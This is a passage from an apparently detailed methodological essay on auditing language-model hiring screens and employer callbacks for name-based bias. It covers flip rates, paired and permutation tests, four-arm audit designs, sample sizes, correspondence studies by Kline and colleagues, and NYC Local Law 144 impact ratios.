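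The same distinction separates counterfactual fairness from demographic parity, which requires only that the groups have the same distribution of results. Some researchers have claimed that the two are equivalent. Silva, a co-author of *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced that standard, rejects this claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva calls it trivial to build a predictor that satisfies demographic parity but violates counterfactual fairness. The unstable screen in the table is one such predictor.

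*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves, for a simple model of university admissions, that a counterfactually fair process must satisfy demographic parity if no outside factor influences both an applicant's sex and the admission decision. Under that condition, unequal distributions are evidence that a process is unfair to individuals, but equal distributions are not evidence that it is fair to them.

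### Reading the null results on AI summaries

Nghiem and colleagues ran Kruskal–Wallis tests on the full summaries and found no difference between name groups. Balanced changes do not alter the groups' distributions, so these results do not show how often individual scores changed with the name.

The test statistics also show that the test is unsuitable for matched resumes. With eight unrelated samples from the same population, the statistic would average 7, and it would have to exceed about 14 to be significant. Across the 12 tests on full summaries, it ranged from 0.67 to 1.84 and averaged 1.1, so a name effect would have had to raise it to more than ten times that average to be detected.

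Other null results in the paper come from better-suited permutation tests, which shuffle names only within each matched group and so remove the differences between resumes. Nghiem and colleagues used one of these tests to check whether the name affects what kind of work the factual sentences emphasise. A classifier labelled each sentence as analytical, managerial, technical or social, and no label's share differed between name groups by more than about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the structure of the summaries hardly depends on the name. But the test compares each name group's totals, which would stay the same if a Black woman's name turned a managerial sentence into a social one on one resume and did the reverse on another. Matching the resumes makes a test more sensitive to a consistent difference, but it doesn't reveal effects that cancel out when the auditor adds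 up the results by group before comparing them.

The published tests also don't establish that the groups have equal distributions. The Kruskal–Wallis test compares average ranks. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, a random score from group B is higher than a random score from group A exactly half the time, so the average ranks are equal and the test has almost no chance of detecting the difference. The balance between upward and downward changes in agency doesn't show that the distributions are equal either, because a name that spreads scores out also raises some and lowers others.

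So the summaries could have some unequal spread that the researchers' main tests would miss. A kind of name with more widely spread scores should rank both highest and lowest unusually often. The researchers checked for this in the matched groups whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency and found no such kind of name, but the check covered only a few hundred groups for each model that wrote summaries. The hiring simulation produced 5,000 fit scores per name group in each condition. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, that is enough for a test of spread to detect a difference of about 4% in standard deviation. The paper gives each name group's average score but not its standard deviation.

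### When the groups' resumes differ

In the summary experiment, every name appeared on the same resumes. Real applicants have different resumes, and Nghiem and colleagues list education, career paths, skills and writing style among the differences that make it hard to isolate the effect of a name.

As with the impact ratio, differences between the groups' applicants can hide a name effect or create a gap without one. If group B includes many new graduates and many veterans, while most of group A is in mid-career, a screen that ignores names could give group B more widely spread scores. A Brown–Forsythe test would detect this difference even though names didn't cause it.

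The best-known example of a misleading gap is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* notes that demographic parity is vulnerable to this problem, known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing applicants for the same job avoids the most obvious version of the problem, but those applicants still differ in ways that employers don't record.

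An employer with only its own applicants' scores can best use a distributional test as a warning. The test can show that a different cutoff would produce a large gap between groups, which is useful to know before raising the cutoff or using the ranking in a later hiring step. It can't show whether the names or the resumes caused the gap.

Name swaps remove that ambiguity because every group then has the same resumes. If the B versions have a lower average or a wider spread than the A versions, and the difference is too large to be chance, the change of name caused it. An auditor with a few hundred resumes could test for a difference in the versions' averages and use a Brown–Forsythe test to compare their spreads, preferably shuffling names within each resume to judge significance. If neither test finds a difference, the auditor can still check how much each resume's scores differ across names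 before combining them by group.

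## What repeated runs of the same resume can show

To measure instability in both directions, an auditor has to run the model and score the same resume under several names. The auditor also has to choose a measure that doesn't let gains and losses cancel, as they do in selection rates and most standard tests for paired results.

### Paired tests that still cancel

Suppose an auditor scores ten resumes under an A name and again under a B name. Five resumes gain two points under the B name and five lose two points. The name changes every score, but the paired t-test detects no effect because the average change is zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects no effect, because it ranks the changes by size and compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses, which are equal here. McNemar's test compares the number of resumes that pass only under the A name with the number that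 pass only under the B name, so it detects no effect either if two resumes cross the cutoff in each direction.

An audit's design can determine the result of McNemar's test in advance. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method developed largely at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. Its example has five jobs with 100 candidates each, and nine altered versions of every resume that change details such as sex, age, commute and disability. The software ranks each version in its own pool of 100 and shortlists the top ten. Since every pool has ten places, one candidate moves in whenever another drops out, so the two counts in McNemar's test are always equal, however many candidates change places.

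Yashwant and colleagues also report flip rates of 1.6% to 3.2%, below their 5% limit. Those rates look low partly because most candidates are not close to being shortlisted. At a flip rate of 3.2%, 16% of the shortlisted candidates lose their places, and the 5% limit would allow 25% to lose them. What they call the "impact ratio" is the share of shortlisted candidates who stay on the shortlist after the change, which ranges from 0.84 to 0.92. An impact ratio based on selection rates would be exactly 1.00 for every version.

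### Measures that count changes in both directions

The simplest fix is to ignore the sign of each change before averaging. In the example with ten resumes, the average absolute difference is two points. With more than two names, the auditor can use the range, which is a resume's highest score minus its lowest. For pass/fail results, the auditor can use the flip rate, which counts changes in either direction.

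Opposite effects can't cancel out in any of these measures, but re-run noise makes all of them positive even if names have no effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed answers was better on 500 prompts, then repeated the test unchanged, with randomness switched off. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used repeated runs to estimate the apparent effect that noise alone would produce from changing one detail about a simulated survey respondent. With 100 respondents, its standardised measure would average about 0.09 even if the detail didn't matter.

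The range grows with the number of runs. If the noise follows a bell curve, the range across eight runs is on average 2.5 times the range across two. An auditor should therefore compare the range across eight names with the range across eight re-runs.

For the flip rate, subtracting the noise isolates the name effect exactly. Say a resume passes with probability $p$ under one name and $q$ under another, and the runs are independent. The chance that a name swap changes the result, minus the average chance that a re-run under either name does, is

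$$\bigl[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\bigr]-\bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr]=(p-q)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so resumes that the name helps and resumes that it hurts both add to the total. An excess of four percentage points could mean that the name completely decides the result for four resumes in 100, or that it changes the chance of passing by 50 percentage points, say from 100% to 50%, for 16 in 100.

Squaring also makes small effects hard to detect from the flip rate. If a B name lowers everyone's chance of passing from 50% to 40%, the selection rates differ by ten percentage points, but the excess flip rate is only one percentage point. An auditor should report the direction of the flips as well as their number.

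The medical audit *EQUITRIAGE* seems to contain a case of this. When the researchers changed a patient's name and gender, DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned a different level of urgency 11.9% to 12.0% of the time, whether or not the model could see the change. The 11.9% comes from a condition that removed name, gender and age from both versions, which should have left two identical texts. This flip rate doesn't measure the direction of the changes. When the model saw the name and gender, changes that made the woman's case less urgent outnumbered those that made the man's less urgent by 2.15 to 1, compared with a ratio of 1.00 when the details were removed.

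### An audit with four arms

Re-runs alone can't show whether race or gender causes a name effect, so the auditor needs four sets of runs, or arms, each compared with the original resume.

| Arm | What changes | Compare its flip rate with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Nothing | Zero | Re-run noise |
| Harmless edit | A synonym or some spacing | Re-run | Sensitivity to any small edit |
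| Same-group name | The name, but not the group it suggests | Harmless edit | Extra sensitivity to names as text |
| Other-group name | The name and the group it suggests | Same-group name | The effect of the suggested race or gender |

The audit could go as follows.

1. Collect several hundred resumes, each with a suitable job posting, and fix the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model.
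2. Choose many first names and surnames for each group, and draw from them at random for each resume. Both kinds of name swap should replace the same number of words, with names of similar length and frequency. Seshadri and colleagues matched their names by how often each appears in a large collection of text.
3. Make the harmless edit about as large as the name change, and check that it leaves the applicant's qualifications alone.
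4. Run all four versions of each resume twice (the original, the edited one and the two with new names). Mix the runs in random order on the same servers.
5. Score each resume separately, unless the employer's own screen compares applicants. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), forcing models to choose between two resumes produced an impact ratio of 0.39 that came from the format and order of the resumes, with no genuine bias behind it.
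6. For each resume, record the absolute difference in score and whether the result flipped, and only then average within each arm.

For all of this, the auditor must be able to submit altered applications to the screen but doesn't need to see inside the model. An employer that buys its screening software may need the vendor's permission to submit them.

*EQUITRIAGE* comes closest to this design, and its results show why the servers matter. For Gemini-3-Flash, running the same case twice changed the urgency level 0.4% of the time. A new name from the same group changed it 18.5% of the time and a new gender 19.2%, but strangely, a new name and gender together changed it only 11.7% of the time. A woman's name next to the word "male" might confuse a model, which could explain the gender-only result but not the result for same-group names.

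A more likely reason is that the runs with a single change used a different company's servers from the originals. DeepSeek's runs all used the same service, and its results are in the expected order, at 9.9% for a same-group name, 11.0% for gender and 12.0% for both. Most of the flips would therefore have happened even with a new name from the same group.

Harmless edits are just as useful, because they show how easily a model's decision changes. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on decisions in ten fields, including hiring. Changing the punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, while changing the person's name or stated background flipped 2.2% on average. These figures show no sign of a name effect beyond the models' general sensitivity to small edits. But the 5% is a single baseline for all the models, and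 each model needs its own. The shared figure is surely too high for some of them, such as GLM-5, which flipped on only 1.1% of all the edits meant to reveal bias.

### A permutation test within each resume

To get a p-value, the auditor can run each resume under four A names and four B names. The difference between its average A score and its average B score, without the sign, is the resume's gap. The auditor averages the gaps over all resumes, then shuffles the A and B labels among each resume's eight scores, recalculates the average, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the group doesn't matter, the real labels are no different from another shuffle. The p-value is

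$$\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with an average gap at least as large as the real one}}{1+10{,}000}.$$

This test can detect instability in both directions because it drops the sign of each resume's result before averaging. The permutation tests that Nghiem and colleagues ran on summary content instead added up the results by group first.

The same method can test a single resume, but four names from each group provide only weak evidence. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two sets of four, and the largest possible gap appears in two of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/70, or 0.029. Among 1,000 resumes that names don't affect, about 29 would reach that level by chance. A small audit can therefore show that names affect scores without identifying which applicants were affected. With nine names from each group, the lowest possible p-value is 0.00004, which is low enough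 to stand out among 1,000 tests.

Basu and Chakraborty propose a different randomisation test. They replace random words in the same part of the text 20 times, which is a good control. They count a case as a "win" if the deliberate swap flips the decision more often than the random replacements do on average, and they take a win rate above 55% to confirm that the swap has a systematic effect. But a case can be a win only if the swap flips the decision, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. Their highest flip rate for any field and type of edit, with the models pooled, was 22.6%, so the test as they define it would fail to confirm even a strong effect.

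### How many resumes an audit needs

Suppose re-runs or same-group swaps flip 5% of results and other-group swaps flip 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of comparisons in each arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.05(0.95)+0.09(0.91)\bigr]}{(0.09-0.05)^2}\approx 635.$$

Smaller differences take far more comparisons to detect. Telling 7% from 5% takes about 2,200 per arm, and telling 6% from 5% takes about 8,200. A screen whose results vary less between runs of the same resume needs fewer comparisons. For example, telling 5% from 1% takes about 280 per arm.

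These numbers hold only if every comparison comes from a different resume. Eight names give 28 pairs per resume, so 23 resumes would supply 644 pairs, but the sample would still contain only 23 resumes. If most of them happened to be fragile, the measured flip rate would be far too high.

The formula also assumes that the arms are independent. If the same resumes go through every arm, fragile ones will tend to flip in several of them, and the auditor can use this overlap by comparing the arms resume by resume. McNemar's test, applied to flips instead of passes, compares the number of resumes that flip only with an other-group name to the number that flip only with a same-group name. If four of the five points of baseline flips come from resumes that flip in both arms, about 290 resumes are enough.

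Even 635 resumes would need only 5,080 runs under the plan above. Nghiem and colleagues generated far more summaries to study rare changes across many jobs and groups, but an employer testing one screen can use far fewer.

Testing many pairs of groups requires a larger sample to limit false alarms. With 28 pairs, an auditor who tests each at the 5% level should expect 1.4 false alarms if names don't matter. Dividing the significance level by 28 solves this, but about doubles the required sample, to 1,270 comparisons per pair. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$th one with $0.05k/28$, and limits the expected share of false findings among findings.

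Basu and Chakraborty run 330 tests, each on only ten cases. A single result would stand out on its own against their 5% baseline only if at least five of the ten decisions flipped. It would be better to start with one test that pools all the other-group swaps, and look at particular pairs only if that result is significant.

### Cutoffs, rankings and wording

A name can flip a result only if it moves the score across the cutoff, so the same screen can have a high flip rate at one employer and a low one at another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that changes an applicant's protected traits to those of the advantaged group, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. An earlier version measured only how much of the score came from protected traits, not how close the score was to the cutoff. On census data,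 it did worse than chance at identifying the decisions that changed, with an AUC of 0.265.

The auditor should use the employer's actual cutoff but also report the others, in case the employer changes it. The average absolute difference is a convenient summary. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, two scores that differ by three points fall on opposite sides of exactly three cutoffs. Adding the flip rates at every cutoff therefore gives the average absolute difference:

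$$\text{average of }|s_1-s_2|=\sum_{c=2}^{10} f(c),$$

where $f(c)$ is the flip rate at cutoff $c$.

When an employer ranks applicants, whether one person makes the shortlist depends on the other applicants. The auditor should change one applicant's name at a time and leave the others alone, since in a real pool one person's name doesn't affect anyone else's. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses the simpler measure of how often an edit changes which of two candidates scores higher. It also checks whether the screen gives higher scores to candidates the researchers designed to be stronger. Without such a check, a screen that gave everyone the same score would get a perfect result.

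If a recruiter reads the summary, there may be no score to compare, so the auditor has to measure the text and can treat the absolute difference in agency or tone like a difference in score. Seshadri and colleagues asked human resources staff which summaries they preferred and concluded that automatic measures such as readability, tone and subjectivity were good proxies for those preferences. That is some reason to take such measures seriously, although the agency score wasn't among them. If a second model scores the summary, the auditor should also run that model several times on the same text, because noise in its scores will otherwise look like instability in the summaries.

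### Unfair or merely arbitrary

The formula for the excess flip rate separates two complaints an applicant might have. The first is that the name changed the chance of passing. In a name-swap audit, counterfactual fairness requires $p=q$ for every resume, not just an average of zero for $p-q$. The second complaint is that the result depended on luck. A screen that tossed a coin for each applicant would be counterfactually fair because the coin ignores the name, but applicants could still object that their results were random.

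A name swap can't fully test counterfactual fairness in the strict sense. If an applicant had belonged to a different group, their school, hobbies and career might also have been different, and working out how requires a causal model of those influences. Barach argues for asking only whether the screen's own use of protected traits changed the decision, which anyone who can query the screen can answer. With a language model, though, scoring each version of the resume once isn't enough, because random variation between runs can also change the decision.

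Researchers had studied arbitrary results before language models became common in hiring. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) draws on work by Marx and colleagues (2020) and Black and colleagues (2022) on "predictive multiplicity", where models that perform about equally well overall give different results for the same individual. An employer that replaces one such model with another may see no change in its hiring statistics while different people get interviews, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their names.

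How much this harms applicants depends partly on whether it happens to the same person repeatedly. Nghiem and colleagues cite the philosophers Creel and Hellman (2022) for the view that systematic arbitrary exclusion is harmful whichever direction it takes. Noise between runs is arbitrary but not very systematic, because someone who applies to 20 employers gets a new random result from each. But if all 20 use the same model and it reliably undervalues that person's resume under that name, the person could be shut out of every job. The summary experiment paired each resume with three job postings, so its data could show whether the same name hurts the same resume each time. That would show how serious the problem is better than the flip rate alone.

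### Flagging fragile resumes

The same-name re-run check that Nghiem and colleagues propose is easy to run and doesn't require the employer to know or guess anyone's race. But a single re-run misses most of the fragile resumes. For Gemma, in the matched groups where any re-run crossed the tail threshold, only about a quarter of the re-runs did. If the re-runs are independent, five per applicant would catch around three-quarters of the fragile resumes.

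Re-running the same resume more times can't reveal a name's effect if the model's output is repeatable but sensitive to the name. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash's urgency levels almost never changed when the input stayed the same, but changing the name and gender altered them 11.7% of the time. Re-runs alone would have flagged almost none of those cases.

Running each resume under a few names from different groups would catch both problems. It costs about the same, and the employer still doesn't need to know the applicant's group.

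### Hiding names, averaging and fixed rules

Removing the name before the model reads the resume would be simpler, and the output then couldn't depend on the name. This is technically easy. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used an automatic filter that found every Japanese candidate's name in its prompts. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing name, gender and age cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the level of its re-run noise. Its agreement with human nurses barely fell.

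Other details in a resume can also suggest a person's background, which is the usual objection to hiding names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 variants of 100 Singaporean resumes without names, and found that details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering could still affect the outcome. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found bias when anonymised resumes mentioned either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The colleges' prestige might also have contributed, but the bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. These findings are a reason to take further measures while still hiding names.

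Hiding names also does not reduce noise. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Nemotron-3-Super still gave different urgency levels to the two texts in 63.5% of pairs after all identifying details were removed. Those two texts should have been identical, so the cause looks more like a very erratic model than the failure of blinding the paper describes.

Telling the model to ignore demographics is less reliable than hiding them. In the same audit, that instruction reduced Gemini's gap between men and women in urgent ratings by 73% but left its flip rate at 11.7%. An auditor who looked only at group rates would have judged the instruction a success. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

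Averaging several runs reduces noise, but it can increase a name's effect on who passes. Suppose a resume's scores average 6.4 under one name and 5.6 under another, with a cutoff of 6. In a single run, noise gives the resume some chance of passing under either name. After enough averaging, it nearly always passes under the first name and fails under the second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly notes that a model's preference for whichever answer comes first can survive averaging over repeated trials. Averaging over a fixed set of names avoids this problem because every applicant's resume is then scored under the same names.

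Another approach is to use the model only to extract facts. Basu and Chakraborty had models enter facts into fixed fields, then had a simple program decide by set rules. Across all their edits, including name changes, this reduced flips for seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49%. No hiring decisions flipped. But GPT-5.2's overall flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. Fixed rules are also unsuitable for many jobs.

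An employer could drop the evaluative sentence from each summary and keep the facts. Nghiem and colleagues suggest producing the two parts separately, but they did not simulate a judge that reads only the factual sentences. The wording of those sentences also changed with the name, so an employer would have to test whether dropping the evaluative sentence makes the scores any steadier.

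## Field experiments on employers that found bias in both directions

Labour economists were testing employers with name swaps long before anyone tested language models this way. In a correspondence study, researchers send fictitious applications to real job openings, assign the names at random and record which applicants the employer contacts. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago under names typical of Black or white Americans. According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 resumes to 1,300 ads, and resumes with white names received 50% more callbacks. That is an impact ratio of about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

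But the 50% is an average over all employers. If half had favoured white names and half had favoured Black names just as strongly, the average gap would have been zero. Researchers later found something close to this for gender.

### A zero average across 108 firms

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each job in a different county, and aimed to send eight applications per job, four with Black names and four with white names. About half the names were women's. They counted how many applications led to a call, text or email within 30 days.

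The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.92. Contact rates for men and women differed by 0.02 points, and the data rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points.

The gender gap varied more between firms than the racial gap did (standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.9 points), but an auditor who pooled all the firms would conclude that gender made no difference. Kline and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that no firm discriminates against men and, more narrowly (p = 0.05), the hypothesis that no firm discriminates against women. The results for race were consistent with some firms favouring white names and none favouring Black names.

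Most firms had gender gaps near zero, and a few had large ones in either direction. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 56% of the total, ignoring direction. At four clothing retailers, men's names were at an estimated disadvantage of 6.1 points on average. At two wholesalers of durable goods, women's names were at a disadvantage of 3.4 points.

Within each of these firms, the bias runs mostly in one direction, so the firm's own selection counts can reveal it. A clothing store that contacted 27% of women and 21% of equally qualified men would have an impact ratio of 0.78 and fail the four-fifths rule. The gaps cancel only in counts pooled across firms.

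### Measuring each gap twice

The researchers couldn't use the spread of firms' measured gaps as the spread of their actual bias, because chance also makes the gaps vary. Suppose a firm receives 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and each applicant has a 24% chance of being contacted. Chance alone would give the firm's measured gap a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, as large as the real differences between firms. Among a hundred such unbiased firms, some would appear to favor men and others women.

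The way around this is to measure each firm's gap twice, using separate applications.

1. Divide the firm's jobs at random into two halves.
2. Calculate the gap between men's and women's contact rates in each half.
3. Multiply the two gaps.
4. Average the products over all the firms, and subtract the square of the average gap.

If the firm's true gap is $\Delta$, the two measurements are $\Delta+e_1$ and $\Delta+e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are chance errors. Their product is

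$$(\Delta+e_1)(\Delta+e_2)=\Delta^2+\Delta(e_1+e_2)+e_1e_2.$$

The errors are independent and average zero, so the last two terms also average zero, leaving $\Delta^2$. Squaring a single measurement would give, on average, $\Delta^2$ plus the variance of the error, because a squared error is never negative.

In this invented example, two firms favour men by three points and two favour women by three points. Positive gaps favour men.

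| Firm | True gap | Gap in first half | Gap in second half | First half squared | Product of halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +5 | +5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | −3 | −5 | −1 | 25 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 |

The average gap is zero in both halves, but the product of each firm's two gaps averages 9, so the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points. Firms 3 and 4 don't cancel out firms 1 and 2 because the product of two negative gaps is positive. The squared gaps average 13, which exceeds the variance of the true gaps by 4, the variance of the errors.

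Now suppose the same errors occurred at four firms with no bias. The gaps would be +2, −2, +2 and −2 in the first half, and +2, −2, −2 and +2 in the second. The squares would average 4, wrongly suggesting that the firms differ, while the products would average zero. The errors cancel exactly in this example but only roughly in real data, so the method needs many firms.

Kline and colleagues use the data more fully by multiplying the gaps for every pair of jobs at a firm. With $J$ jobs, their estimate of the firm's squared gap is

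$$\frac{2}{J(J-1)}\sum_{j<k}\hat\Delta_j\hat\Delta_k,$$

where $\hat\Delta_j$ is the measured gap at job $j$. A firm with 125 jobs supplies 7,750 pairs. The result is the same as squaring the firm's overall gap and subtracting its squared standard error.

They also multiplied gaps from different rounds of applications, sent over more than a year. If a firm had favoured men in one round and women in the next, the product would have been negative. The standard deviation of the gender gaps was 2.9 points by this method, and 2.7 when they multiplied gaps from different states. The firms' preferences were therefore fairly stable over time and across states.

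### Which firms, and which jobs?

Showing that some firms discriminate is much easier than identifying which ones do. When Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of false findings to 5%, they identified 23 firms that discriminate against Black applicants but only one that discriminates by gender, a clothing retailer that favours women over men. They estimate that at least 17% of the firms treat men and women differently, so most of those firms remain unidentified after hundreds of applications to each.

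The firms with the worst racial bias could still pass the four-fifths rule. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the companies on their treatment of Black applicants. The five firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.82.

Screening software might explain why firms differ, since 83 of the 108 used a hiring website run by an outside company. Kline, Rose and Walters write that the choice of website explains only 0.1% of the variation in racial gaps, but they seem to have misplaced a decimal point. The standard deviation was about 0.6 points between websites and 1.85 between firms, so the choice of website explains about 10% of the variance, and other causes explain the rest. For gender gaps, the estimate is below 1% but very imprecise.

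A firm can also contain jobs with different biases, perhaps because different managers do the hiring. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, look for discrimination at single jobs, where a researcher can send only a handful of applications. They treat each job as having a fixed chance $p$ of calling back a man and $q$ of calling back a woman. The squared difference is

$$(p-q)^2=p^2+q^2-2pq.$$

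Averaged over jobs, $p^2$ is how often two men who apply for the same job both get a callback, $q^2$ is the same for two women, and $pq$ is how often a man and a woman both do. Estimating these terms therefore requires at least two applications from each group per job. The formula gives the same quantity as the excess flip rate in a name-swap audit of a language model.

The 2020 working-paper version of *Reasonable Doubt* applies this approach to an experiment by Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vazquez (2014), who sent eight applications to each of 802 job openings in Mexico City. Women received callbacks 13.8% of the time and men 10.8%, an impact ratio of 0.78. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would conclude that these employers disadvantage men. Kline and Walters estimate that at least 19% of the jobs discriminated against men and at least 9% against women. The gap in callback chances had a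 standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points across jobs, which corresponds to an excess flip rate of about 3.3 percentage points.

They can also estimate how likely it is that a particular job discriminates, by combining its callbacks with the pattern across all the jobs. If an employer in the Mexican experiment called back four women and no men, the chance that it discriminated against men was at least 97%. If it called back one man and no women, the chance that it discriminated against women was at least 85%.

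Such figures depend a good deal on the statistical model. In a US experiment on race with four applications per job, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 85% of the employers who called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. Their simpler model of the same data puts the share at 62%, below that minimum. Using the simpler model, they calculate that a regulator sending ten applications per job would catch only 7% to 10% of the jobs where employers discriminate, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others.

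### How a language model differs from a biased firm

A firm's bias recurs across its job openings, so a pattern found in half of its jobs can be checked against the other half. Kline and colleagues used the first three rounds of applications to predict each firm's racial gap in the last two, and the predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the true gaps. If a firm favours men across dozens of counties, it is reasonable to attribute the preference to the firm.

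A name may raise the score a language model gives one resume and lower the score it gives the next. If these effects cancel out, the model is like a single firm whose average gap is zero. Dividing the resumes into two halves and multiplying the two average gaps would then give a result close to zero, no matter how many individual scores depended on the name.

The effect is also harder to locate because it may depend on a specific combination of model, prompt, resume and job posting. A new version of the model could remove it from one resume and create it in another. In the summary experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, most resumes with a large change after a name swap also had a large change when the name stayed the same, so the same combination may not produce the same shift twice.

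One of the economists' tools fails for this reason. To estimate how many jobs discriminate at all, Kline, Rose and Walters prove that the share must be at least

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps across jobs. For race, with an average of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of 7.3, at least 7% of the jobs discriminated against Black names. But when the average is zero, the formula gives a minimum of zero, even if every job discriminates.

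### Multiplying gaps in an audit of a language model

Measuring every gap twice carries over if the auditor treats each resume like a firm. The auditor scores the resume twice under an A name and twice under a B name, pairs the runs to get two gaps, and multiplies them. If the scores are 7 and 6 under the A name and 5 and 5 under the B name, the gaps are 2 and 1 and the product is 2. The average of these products over many resumes estimates the average squared effect of the name, with the noise between runs removed.

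Repeated testing is easier with a model than with an employer. An employer who gets too many similar applications may stop reading them or notice the experiment. Kline and Walters found no sign of this with up to eight applications per job, but they suspect that many more would cause problems. If a model handles each resume in a separate run, earlier resumes don't affect later ones, so an auditor can run the same resume hundreds of times and even estimate the name's effect on that resume.

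Multiplying gaps can also help separate race or gender from the text of a name, if each gap uses different names. Suppose the first gap compares Emily with Lakisha, and the second compares Anne with Keisha. The two gaps are

$$g+u_1+e_1\quad\text{and}\quad g+u_2+e_2,$$

where $g$ is the effect of the group on this resume, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the model's reactions to those particular names, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are re-run noise. If the auditor draws the names at random from large pools for every resume, the reactions to particular names average out along with the noise, and the average product estimates $g^2$. This would complement the same-group swaps in the four-arm audit.

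The summaries that Nghiem and colleagues have already generated would allow this calculation for gender, because the men's and women's names within each racial or ethnic group shared a surname. The difference in agency between the white woman's and the white man's summaries is one measure of the gender effect, and the difference between the Black woman's and the Black man's is a second measure that uses different first names. The calculation wouldn't work for race, because each group had only one surname, so a reaction to the surnames would affect both the racial gap between the men and the racial gap between the women.

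Comparing each name's average result is a weaker check. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex, and concluded that names mainly signal an applicant's race and gender. But those contact rates are averages over all the firms, so a name that helped at some firms and hurt at others would look neutral. Averaging also hid gender effects in *A Discrimination Report Card*, where Kline and colleagues sorted first names into two grades by contact rate. The grades strongly predicted a name's race but not its sex, even though sex clearly affected contact rates at some firms.

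A job title may be the closest equivalent to a firm in the summary experiment, since opposite preferences in different jobs could cancel as they did across the 108 companies. To check for this, an auditor could split the resumes for each of the 232 job titles into two halves, calculate the average gender gap in each half, multiply the two gaps, and average the products over all the titles. If the pooled gap is near zero, a clearly positive average would mean that the model consistently favors men's names in some jobs and women's in others. The auditor should keep versions of the same career in the same half, because their shared text could otherwise make the two gaps agree for reasons unrelated to the job.

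## Published bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers some hiring software, known in the law as automated employment decision tools. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

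### Two versions of the impact ratio

The calculations in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) follow the federal Uniform Guidelines. For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. There is no passing mark, and according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

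Combining sex with race produces 14 groups, some of them tiny. In the rule's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The example also contains a mistake. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants with 204 selected, while another lists 395 with 172 selected. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. With the second table's numbers, the Hispanic ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

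For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median score of all applicants. In this invented example, each B score is twice as far from 50 as the matching A score.

| Group | Scores | Above the median of 50 | 55 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44, 46, 48, 52, 54, 56 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| B | 38, 42, 46, 54, 58, 62 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
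| Impact ratio | | 1.00 | 0.50 |

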